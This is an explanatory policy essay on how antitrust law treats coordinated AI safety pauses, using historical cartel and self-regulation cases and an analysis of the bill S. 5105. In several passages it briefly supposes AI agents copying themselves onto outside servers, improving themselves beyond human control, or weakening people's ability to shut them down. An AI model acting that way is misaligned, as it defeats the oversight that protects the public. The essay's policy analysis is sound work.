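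It is less clear how much the agreement cost students. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that the exemption had not significantly affected what students paid or whether they enrolled. Harvard and Princeton stayed out of the group, and Princeton replaced student loans with grants in 2001, as one would hope a maverick would. But these were two of the richest universities in the country, so their generosity is weak evidence of what the group's members would have offered without an agreement.

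### Broadcasters and television violence

Congress gave television companies a much shorter exemption in 1990. Broadcasters had once kept a voluntary code that, among other things, limited the minutes of advertising in each hour. They presented the limits as a service to viewers. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the limits made advertising time scarcer and more expensive. Both accounts were plausible, since viewers may enjoy fewer commercials even if stations can charge more for each one. A judge held one of the advertising rules illegal in 1982, and the broadcasters' association abandoned the code.

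After that, television executives said that antitrust law prevented them from even discussing a joint policy on violence. Senator Paul Simon's Television Program Improvement Act exempted joint discussions and voluntary guidelines on violence from antitrust law for three years, but it did not exempt boycotts. Antitrust law therefore still protected a station that ignored the guidelines if its competitors tried to punish it together.

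The companies made modest use of the three-year exemption. ABC, CBS and NBC published common standards in December 1992, two years into it, and agreed the next summer to show warnings before violent programmes. The exemption lapsed at the end of 1993. Congress evidently wanted more, because in 1996 it required new television sets to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The Act had let the networks cooperate, but it did not remove the profit from showing a violent programme that drew a large audience.

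### The spirits industry's advertising ban

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. The ban was part of their trade association's voluntary code, and the industry presented it as a responsible way to keep liquor advertising away from children. The ban also helped the distillers avoid a stricter law and could save them money. If ten of them would each spend $20 million a year on television advertising, mostly to take customers from one another, a ban they all obeyed would save them up to $200 million a year.

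Seagram, a large member of the trade association, broke the ban in June 1996 with a commercial for Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Five months later, despite criticism from President Clinton, the association dropped the ban, which had covered television for almost fifty years. The national networks still refused the advertisements. NBC agreed to take them in December 2001 but reversed its decision three months later, after protests.

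Seagram argued that beer and wine companies had always advertised on television, and that a standard serving of beer, wine or spirits contains about the same amount of alcohol. This is a strong reason to doubt how much the ban could achieve. If 80% of the drinking it discouraged moved to beer, and beer did as much harm per serving, the ban prevented only a fifth of the harm it was supposed to prevent. A rule for all alcohol would have made more sense, but the brewers did not want to join.

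Seagram was a maverick on advertising, since it broke an understanding among its rivals without cutting its prices or changing its product. It is uncertain whether this harmed the public. Americans drank about as much per person in 2000 as in 1996, which suggests that breaking the ban did little harm in its first years. But this evidence is weak, because the networks refused to air liquor advertisements and most viewers still saw few of them.

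### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most encouraging example is nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site, grade it and report to its managers. The institute shares the grades with the chief executives of all the companies, so the head of a badly run plant faces pressure from the others. It also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses.

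The companies had a strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees summed this up in the title of a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Suppose 50 companies would each lose $200 million if any one of them had a serious accident. A company that reduced another's chance of an accident by one percentage point would save itself an expected $2 million and the industry as a whole an expected $100 million.

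Safety did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The institute cannot take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also became stricter after the accident. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute needed the regulator. The institute had pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve for years, but the company had not changed enough. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the chief executive soon left.

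This worked without anyone restricting output or keeping a rival out. The operators also hardly competed. Most were local monopolies whose prices were set by state regulators, so a company could explain its mistakes to another without risking losing customers to it. Since the late 1990s, many reactors have sold their power in competitive wholesale markets, and the institute has survived the change. But a reactor's owner in such a market can usually sell all the power it makes at the going price, so it still loses little by helping another plant run safely. Frontier AI labs take customers from one another, so they have more to lose by sharing their mistakes.

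## How a regulator could tell a safety restraint from a cartel

A safety restraint and a cartel both keep something off the market that customers would buy, and either can raise its members' profits. Suppose a genuine safety pause delays $700 million of a lab's sales but saves it $1 billion in rushed computing costs. The lab comes out $300 million ahead, so higher profits alone don't show that a restraint is a cartel.

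A regulator can't tell the two apart by motive either, because motives are usually mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic's next model would be late, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have expected weaker competition or fewer disasters, and one morning's price rise doesn't show which.

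A regulator can learn more from an agreement's terms and its members' conduct than from their motives, which don't settle whether the restraint is good. The engineers who banned competitive bidding may have sincerely worried about bridges, and bootleggers sometimes support a good law for selfish reasons. A good test is one that a safety group can pass easily but a cartel can pass only by giving up its profit. None of the tests below is perfect, because firms that know them can draft agreements to get around them.

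### The hazard and the limit

A safety group should be able to name the hazard and produce evidence for it. If the labs report that an agent copied itself onto an outside server in 4 of 100 test runs, other people can check that result. A cartel is better served by citing a vague danger, such as irresponsible development, which can justify whatever limit suits its members.

The members can game this test by choosing which results to report. If a harmless agent has a 5% chance of failing any one test by accident, and the members run 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that it fails at least one. The regulator should ask for every result, and give more weight to tests the members chose before they knew the outcome.

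The limit should also apply to the hazard rather than to price or total output. A rule that no agent may open accounts on outside servers until it passes a containment test meets this standard. A rule that no lab may release more than one model a year restricts output whether or not the models are dangerous, and a cartel would prefer it because scarcity raises prices. Once the restraint begins, the regulator can monitor the price of the safe agents, which labs should still compete to sell if they are holding back only the dangerous ones. A rise in that price is a warning, though not proof, because customers who can't get the other agents may bid up the price of the safe ones.

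In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, urged the American antitrust agencies to protect joint safety testing of AI, but not naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers. A bare agreement to pause is an agreement on output, so it would probably not be protected, even if the companies had good reasons for it.

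With AI, the same feature may be both dangerous and valuable. An agent that can work for three days without supervision is more useful than one that needs checking every hour, but it can also do more damage before anyone notices. Labs could describe a limit on working time as a way to reduce the hazard, but it would also reduce quality. The regulator would have to ask whether a narrower rule, perhaps on what the agent may access during those three days, would remove most of the danger.

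### Triggers, end dates and outside checks

Cartel members profit for as long as their restraint lasts, so they want it to be open-ended, whereas a safety group should want its restraint to end when the danger does. The group should state in its agreement which test result starts the restraint, which lifts it and who decides. The agreement should also lapse on a fixed date unless the group produces new evidence. Members can get around these terms by renewing automatically, or by setting a threshold for lifting the restraint that no model will meet.

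An end date also makes collusion harder, because an arrangement with a known last day tends to break down before then. An honest pause can break down the same way, so it needs a penalty that does not depend on the members' future dealings with one another, such as a government fine.

Cartels need outside verification too, so its presence doesn't show that a restraint is about safety. In 2003 the European Commission held a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, partly responsible for a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics. The consultancy had worked out how far each member strayed from its agreed sales and had kept cartel documents in its safe. The regulator therefore has to ask whether an auditor measures the hazard and reports to a public authority, as a safety auditor does, or measures sales and reports to the members, as a cartel's auditor does.

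A group can also pass this test with an auditor that has no power. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. A lab can ignore an evaluator who can only write a critical report.

### Information, entry and alternatives

Labs that repair a shared flaw need to know how the flaw works, but not what their rivals charge, which customers they are pursuing or what they plan to launch. A cartel needs that commercial information to tell which members are cheating. A safety group loses little by adopting safeguards that Abbott lists, such as aggregated or anonymous data, independent administrators and clean rooms, which are closed settings where selected staff can use sensitive data without passing it to their colleagues in sales.

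A pause reveals some commercial information whatever the safeguards. If a lab tells a rival that its agent has failed a test and that it has stopped work, the rival learns that the lab's launch will be late. The lab could instead notify an evaluator, who would tell the other labs only which test to run on their own models, but they might still guess that a competitor had failed the test and delayed its launch.

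The regulator also has to see the rules for how firms share information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information. Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Outsiders cannot apply the test without those details, though the lack of detail is not evidence of collusion.

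Any firm that meets the safety standard should be able to join on the same terms. The regulator can check the written criteria, the fees, how long certification takes and who hears appeals. A cartel would rather keep newcomers out, and it can do so with a rule that looks neutral. Suppose every member must pay $20 million a year for a team of evaluators. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the small lab's models are much less capable, it probably doesn't need the same team, and a group that cares about safety would base the requirement on how dangerous each lab's models are.

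Finally, no less restrictive arrangement should achieve nearly as much safety. European law already requires this through its test of whether a restriction is indispensable. A cartel would choose the strictest option because it wants the restriction itself. Its members might compare that option only with doing nothing, to make it look necessary.

The regulator should compare what each further step adds in benefits with what it adds in costs. In the earlier example, the six-month pause cost customers $2 billion and spared outsiders $6 billion of expected harm. Suppose a single month of joint repairs would cost customers $0.33 billion and spare outsiders $5 billion. The other five months would then cost customers $1.67 billion and prevent only $1 billion of expected harm. The full pause is better than none, but the public would be better off with one month.

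### How the group treats a maverick

The regulator should give most weight to what happens when a firm breaks the agreement, because a safety group and a cartel care about different breaches.

| What the firm does | Response of a safety group | Response of a cartel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets the safety standard and cuts its price | Accepts it | Punishes it |
| Keeps its price high and fails the standard | Withdraws its certificate or reports it | Has little reason to act |

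In the earlier worked example, a cartel that followed the safety rule sold 35 units at $65 and earned $1,225. If a maverick follows the same rule but undercuts the cartel until the price falls to $30, that profit disappears while the harm per unit stays at $5. Total harm rises from $175 to $350 because the firms sell twice as many units, but welfare still rises. If the group says it opposes the price cut because of the extra $175 of harm, it should ask for a stricter standard for everyone, since punishing the maverick mainly protects the $1,225 profit.

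The group could punish a discounter without a price war, by delaying its certificate, cutting it off from incident reports or pressing a cloud provider to drop it. The regulator should compare how the group treats a discounter and a full-price member with similar test results. If the first waits nine months for a certificate and the second waits two, the group should have to explain the difference. But with only four or five labs in the market, one slow certificate could be a coincidence.

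The group should also let members exceed the standard, because a safety group has no reason to cap safety. A cap would give rivals the kind of assurance the German carmakers wanted, that nobody would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

A firm that skips the safeguards is a harder case, because a group genuinely concerned with safety also wants to stop it. American and European law both make a private boycott risky even if the target deserves it, so the group should take its evidence to the authorities. If the group prefers to punish the firm itself, the regulator should find out why.

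The main weakness of this test is that a regulator reviewing a new proposal has no conduct to examine. If no maverick ever appears, nobody can tell whether the members are content or afraid. The regulator can ask for written terms that let every member cut its price, exceed the standard or leave, and can require the group to report each firm it turns away. It can also ask likely mavericks, such as Cohere, what would keep them out.

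A cartel might keep one small discounter to look competitive. In the model by Kwoka and colleagues, a large incumbent tolerates a small, low-cost entrant even without that motive, because fighting it would cost more than letting it sell. So accepting a discounter with 2% of the market is weak evidence that a group isn't a cartel, but the evidence is much stronger if the discounter has the capacity to take 30%.

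### When the review gets it wrong

Even a careful review will clear some cartels and flag some honest groups. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates. Suppose 30% of proposals are cover for collusion, and a review flags 80% of those and 20% of the genuine ones. For 100 proposals, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover for collusion | 24 | 6 | 30 |
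| Genuine | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

A flagged proposal has a 63% chance of being cover for a cartel, compared with about 10% for a cleared one. More than a third of the flagged groups are therefore honest.

Whether to approve a proposal depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that it is cover, C the cost to the public of approving a cover, and B the cost of blocking a genuine restraint. Approval is right when

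p × C < (1 − p) × B.

At these rates, the regulator should approve even a flagged proposal if B is more than about 1.7 times C. It should refuse a cleared proposal only if C is more than about 9.3 times B.

The six-month pause was worth $4.5 billion to the public if genuine. Suppose a sham pause costs customers $2 billion and makes nobody safer. Approving a flagged proposal then carries an expected loss of $1.26 billion, while refusing it gives up an expected benefit of $1.66 billion. The regulator should approve even a flagged proposal, so the review doesn't change the decision. If the sham would last a year and cost customers $4 billion, the expected loss from approval rises to $2.53 billion, and the regulator should approve only cleared proposals. Keeping approvals short can therefore be as valuable as reviewing proposals accurately, because it limits how much a cartel can take from customers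 before the next review.

An American court that counts only effects on customers would reach a different answer, because blocking the genuine pause saves customers $1.5 billion. B is then negative, and even a perfectly accurate review could not justify approval.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that 30% of proposals are cover. If only 10% were, a flagged proposal would be cover 31% of the time. If 60% were, a cleared proposal would be cover 27% of the time. If the share stayed at 30% but companies learned to draft around the tests, so that the review caught only half of the covers instead of 80%, a cleared proposal would be cover 21% of the time.

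Some honest groups will never apply because, as Lawfare notes, fear of enforcement deters cautious companies. If half of the genuine groups stay away and all the cartels apply, the share of applications that are cover for a cartel rises from 30% to 46%. A suspicious regulator could then see the applications as confirming the suspicion.

Abbott considers it unusually harmful to block innocent cooperation in fast-moving markets, because the products it would have created may never appear. This is a good argument for leniency towards joint research and testing, but not towards a pause, since mistakenly approving a pause would itself keep products from appearing. The better argument for leniency towards a pause is that a government can break up a cartel and make it pay damages, but can't undo a catastrophe. A regulator who applied that argument without limit would approve every pause, so the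 regulator must also require evidence that the pause meaningfully reduces the chance of catastrophe.

The regulator can also respond to a flag by asking for different terms. If it asks the group to stop sharing launch dates and to admit a discounter, an honest group gives up little by agreeing, while a cartel may lose most of what it wanted and withdraw. The regulator may learn more from the group's response than from the original review.

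### The 2026 pacing proposal

The pacing proposal has changed since September, from coordination among companies to the law that Amodei outlined in November. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Besides embedded evaluators, Parekh lists these terms:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
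- Government or licensed outside testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Companies would wait, for 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

| Test | Coordination among companies (September) | Outline of a law (November) |
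| --- | --- | --- |
| Named hazard with evidence | Meets | Meets |
| Limit on the hazard, not on price or output | Fails as worded | The wait largely meets it; the thresholds depend on their levels |
| Triggers and an end date | Unspecified | The wait has a length; the levels of the thresholds are open |
| Outside verification | Meets on paper | Meets on paper, with power to block |
| No exchange of commercial plans | Unspecified | Less of a concern, since each company would answer to the government |
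| Open entry | Fails for Chinese labs | Unspecified |
| No less restrictive alternative | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fair treatment of a price cutter | Unspecified | Unspecified, though no listed term restricts prices |

The proposal is strongest in identifying the hazard. Amodei named recursive self-improvement and a particular incident, which METR also investigated. Google DeepMind, a rival, has since supplied further evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's gains. The evidence that this process will escape human control is much weaker.

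The September wording defines the limit itself poorly. It called for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and progress is most of what these companies compete on. Amodei could reply that "unchecked" confines the limit to progress that nobody has made safe, since the same essay describes pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models. But until someone defines "checked", companies could use the phrase to justify slowing down almost anything. OpenAI's version has the same problem. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can get.

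The waiting period is much better aimed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which its safety and security teams can use a new model but its capability researchers can't. The wait does not by itself stop the company from selling the model. It could still be a severe limit for a company that trains models often. If a lab finishes four frontier models a year, a 14-day rule would keep its capability researchers from using the newest model for 56 days of that year. The proposed law would do so for 240 to 360 days, and at the upper end they could almost never use the newest model to build the next one.

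The triggers need more work, because "significantly more capable" could mean many things and someone has to set the capability thresholds. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote twelve days before the second essay that no one knew what pacing meant or how to put it into practice. The November outline addresses part of this complaint. The end of Anthropic's delay to its own next model is less clearly defined, since the company will start training in January only if it is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. That condition is acceptable for a company acting alone but would be a poor term in an agreement between rivals, because each could keep the others waiting.

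The September plan excludes Chinese labs because of where they are, whatever standard they meet. There may be good security reasons for this, and Amodei leaves those labs to talks between governments, but a regulator should treat the exclusion as a separate restriction that needs its own justification. The November outline would spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, which a cartel would be unlikely to do. But a company that catches up will have to satisfy licensed testers, and the incumbents should have no say in which testers get a licence.

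Amodei has only partly addressed the alternatives to limiting pace. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that liability is not enough to ensure safety without regulation. This supports adding rules, but a regulator would still want to know why risk assessments, testing and evaluators would fail without a limit on pace.

Anthropic's conduct is evidence both for and against the need for an agreement. The company delayed its next model by at least six weeks without one, so rivals don't need a pact to slow down a little. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and few labs would repeat that several times alone.

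The thresholds would reward an entrant that competes on safety, because a lab that improved its safeguards faster could also advance faster. A uniform waiting period offers no such reward. Neither rule would stop a company from cutting prices, an issue that hardly comes up in the debate. A private agreement should state that members may cut prices and should bar them from telling one another their launch dates, two terms that a group that only wanted safety could accept immediately.

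### Who could judge the hazard

Antitrust agencies can apply many of these tests without knowing much about AI. Their investigators have long experience finding firms that exchange prices with competitors, rig entry rules or retaliate against discounters. They are less prepared to judge whether an AI agent is dangerous, whether a limit would make it safer, and whether a milder limit would work. One expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that ordinary antitrust principles could handle the problem, but wished for more confidence in how today's agencies would perform.

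The agencies can bring in expertise. The Federal Trade Commission set up an Office of Technology in 2023. A closer precedent is the 2002 judgment in the Justice Department's case against Microsoft, which created a technical committee of three software experts to monitor the company. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The experts had offices on Microsoft's campus and access to its source code, as an embedded evaluator would. Their job was easier in one respect, because they were checking whether a company had obeyed a court order, whereas experts on AI would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

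A regulator can ask how much a pause lowers the probability of disaster, which is easier than estimating the total risk. The six-month pause left customers $1.5 billion worse off. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.15 percentage points. Experts who disagree about the total risk might still agree on whether six months of repairs would lower it by that much. To answer, they would have to say what the labs would do in those months, which would also help show whether the labs have a plan.

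People who are both expert and independent are harder to find. The labs' researchers know the systems best and have the most to gain or lose. METR's evaluators have the skill but depend on the labs for access. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't need the labs' money, though ministers and presidents can change their priorities. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing antitrust law, but members with a stake in the outcome can pack such an organisation's meetings, as the steel companies did.

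A panel chosen in the Microsoft way would at least balance some of these interests, particularly if it published its dissents. It should also hear from competitors outside the group. A company like Cohere has a commercial reason to look for flaws in a standard that larger labs wrote, and its engineers would know how to find them. But it has the same reason to play down a real danger, so the panel should hear its evidence without giving it a vote.

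## Exemption, guidance or binding rule

If labs agree to slow down together, customers or a government may sue them for it, and a rival may carry on regardless. The US government has five main instruments that could help, but four of them address only the risk of lawsuits.

| Instrument | Protection for firms that cooperate | Effect on a firm that refuses to join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency guidelines | The federal agencies are less likely to sue, but customers and states still can | None |
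| Justice Department business review letter | The department says whether it intends to challenge one proposed plan | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and single instead of treble damages, but not for limits on output | None |
| Statutory exemption, such as the bill S. 5105 | A full defence to damages claims, if the firms can prove that it applies | None |
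| Legal duty to stop at set thresholds | The firms need no agreement, so there is little to sue over | It has to stop too |

### Agency guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, the antitrust agencies had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under a safe harbour in these guidelines, the agencies would normally not challenge agreements among groups with no more than 20% of any affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, one of their reasons was that the guidelines did not deal with fast-changing technologies such as AI.

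On 23 February 2026, under a new administration, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into what new guidelines should contain. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) describes the inquiry's aims. Many commenters asked for safe harbours but disagreed about who should be able to use them.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, wants one for work on AI safety and security, partly because it hopes voluntary cooperation will reduce the need for regulation. It points out that the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which is still in force, covers technical data such as IP addresses. The statement does not adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards.

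The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) would restore the 20% limit and set a higher limit of 25% for joint research, as in the EU. Groups that outgrew the limit would have two years to adjust, so a research venture would not lose its protection just because it had succeeded.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) sides with startups, in which the firm invests. It supports safe harbours for shared testing and for warnings about misuse, but not for firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. It would measure concentration with the index that merger authorities use, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Four labs with 25% each would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The FTC and DOJ call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so on those illustrative shares the leading labs would get no protection.

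A market-share limit works poorly for safety because it protects small developers but leaves out the labs with the most capable systems. ITIF's preferred rule for joint research has a similar drawback. The 2000 guidelines presumed a research venture lawful if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside it. If six labs can do frontier safety research, three can work together and keep the presumption, but they would lose it if a fourth joined.

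A more generous limit would still not protect a pause. ICLE would keep the old rule that safe harbours do not cover agreements that are illegal per se, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute approvingly quotes Abbott, who would exclude naked agreements on output. Andreessen Horowitz wants exchanges of future output and innovation plans to remain "highly suspect". New guidelines along these lines would help labs test models and report flaws, but labs would still not know whether they could lawfully agree to slow down.

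The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for some in November. Even good guidelines would give firms only limited protection. ICLE itself describes safe harbours as statements of enforcement policy, which do not change the law, so the four consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* could have sued whatever the guidelines said.

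It is hard to know how much cooperation the uncertainty prevents. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared scrutiny if they went further. They may also have been reluctant to show a rival an unreleased product, and a guideline would not change that.

### Review letters and registered ventures

Firms can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. ICLE gives the example of Avanci, a platform that licenses many companies' 5G patents together. In 2020 the department concluded that the platform was unlikely to harm competition and treated the owners' freedom to license their patents separately as a key safeguard.

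A common safety test could have the same safeguard if each lab remained free to release an agent that failed it. A pause removes that freedom, so the Avanci letter offers labs little encouragement to request a similar letter for a pause. Just Security also reports that reviews often take months, and a letter does not stop customers or states from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does limit private lawsuits. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if the members notify the agencies, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss. For the lab in the earlier example, that would cut the expected bill from $600 million to $200 million.

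Just Security argues that the Act rarely suits AI security, because a researcher who finds a flaw needs to warn other labs at once, without first drawing up a formal contract. This objection is fair for emergencies, but a year-long project to build common safety tests could easily register under the Act.

The bigger obstacle for a pause is that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes an amendment for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with specific triggers, a time limit and a review. This would protect the labs from treble damages and the per se rule. But the amendment would also have to require courts to count the $6 billion of harm that outsiders avoid, because under *Professional Engineers* a court applying the rule of reason could otherwise refuse to do so.

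### What S. 5105 would exempt

Cybersecurity is the usual model for a full exemption. In 2014 the agencies said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts such sharing.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026. A press release from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a foreign lab trains a model on the outputs of an American one. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill.

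The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, S. 5105, goes much further than distillation. It would exempt two kinds of conduct:

1. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with that risk.
2. Companies may agree to delay or otherwise limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, for the exclusive purpose of reducing covered risks. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that details the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

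The bill covers six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down.
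- AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of such an outcome or acting for one of the four countries.

A pause after an agent copied itself onto outside servers would fall under the risk about oversight. A limit on automated AI research would fall under the risk about autonomous improvement, the danger Amodei emphasises. So the bill could cover a slowdown, including limits on training. A cap on the general rate of progress would be harder to defend, because the labs would have to explain how slower progress in translation, for example, reduces a specific covered risk.

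The labs would also carry the burden of proof. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a lab sued by a customer would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action" serves another purpose.

Plaintiffs would surely quote Amodei's statement that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. If the test is about executives' thoughts, few companies could pass it. But the definition refers to parts of the action, so a court could look at the terms of the agreement. It would then count a clause requiring labs to disclose their launch dates against them, but not an executive's pleasure at a higher share price. This reading is more sensible, and Congress could make it explicit.

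The bill also doesn't settle whether one lab's bad faith would make the others lose their protection, as one university's admissions policy could under the financial aid exemption. The clause on proof refers to each company's own actions, which suggests it wouldn't.

### What the bill leaves out

The labs would have to give notice of a pause but wouldn't need approval. The bill sets no waiting period, so they could stop work the same day they send the notice. The bill doesn't require an end date or an outside test. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might not learn what the labs had agreed, or why.

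The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a pause that violates antitrust law if the labs fail to prove their purpose, or if the pause is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second ground would let the government argue that work was moving to less careful developers.

Under the bill, the cost to customers is not a ground for stopping a pause. Suppose a pause costs customers $2 billion and prevents $10 million of expected harm. The labs would keep their exemption if they sincerely wanted to prevent the harm and the pause did not increase risk elsewhere. A court might treat the disproportion as evidence of another purpose, but that is an awkward way to control pauses whose costs exceed their benefits. European law directly tests whether a restriction is indispensable, and a similar test would improve the bill.

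A Just Security article, which discloses that its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors' offices, concludes that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That conclusion seems justified for the exchange of technical warnings, where companies have to adopt controls on how they use what they receive, but it seems too strong for secret pauses with no end date.

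### Whether labs could act against a maverick

The bill says that its exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Its exemption for delays has no such list.

Price-fixing would remain illegal, because fixing a price does not delay or limit AI. It is less clear whether market division would. One lab could hold back its medical agent and another its coding agent, citing a different risk for each, and both would face less competition. The only obstacle would be the need to prove an exclusive purpose. A supporter quoted in the press release says the safeguards against market allocation remain "fully intact", which is true for information sharing but too strong for delays.

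Suppose four labs boycott a maverick lab by persuading a cloud provider to stop running the maverick's agent, because they believe that people could not shut the agent down. The four labs have limited the deployment of AI, perhaps only to reduce a covered risk, and the bill does not say that the AI has to be their own.

A judge would probably still hesitate to apply the exemption to a boycott, because American courts tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly and the bill's phrase "coordinated delay or limitation" most naturally describes companies restraining themselves. The labs' lawyers would reply that Congress had ruled out boycotts for one exemption and not for the other. The 1990 exemption for broadcasters avoided this argument by excluding boycotts outright. S. 5105 could do the same by covering only limits on the members' own systems.

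If the four labs leave the fifth alone, the exemption does nothing to restrain it. Under one use of the bill that Just Security proposes, American labs could agree to offer powerful new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese labs could not distil them. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that distillation helped shrink the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. But if several labs have comparable models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one, so a single lab that opened its model to the public could defeat the plan.

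The exemption would have more effect on a lab that joined and then left. Under current law, that lab could refuse to pay a penalty by arguing that the pause was illegal. If the pause were exempt, the lab could no longer argue this, and the other labs could sue it for breach of contract. But the exemption would not protect any of the labs in Europe, where a government's permission is no defence.

Both versions of the bill went to judiciary committees. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's tracking page for the Senate version, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, still listed it as introduced. Senators also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier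 in the year. Antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should enact an exemption when the US Chamber of Commerce surveyed them in November.

Even if S. 5105 passed now, it would probably come too late for the defendants in *Buist*. Its exemption for delays requires notice before the companies act, and the plaintiffs say the defendants have already agreed.

### The dispute over an exemption

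People who argue about "the exemption" often mean different things. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the first half of S. 5105 would largely provide. Law360 describes a request by AI companies for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which is closer to the bill's second half. OpenAI said it would not wait for an exemption, which is risky if the companies are discussing how fast to improve their models.

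Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded at Georgetown University on 15 September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the regulation would protect them from challengers. Law360 reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted a barrier around their position.

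The economics behind this suspicion is sound. A cartel's high profits normally attract new firms that undercut it. If a rule keeps new firms out while an exemption lets the existing ones stop competing, the cartel can last much longer. But the argument is weaker against a company that asks for a binding law and no exemption, since each firm would then answer to the government and not need any agreement with its rivals.

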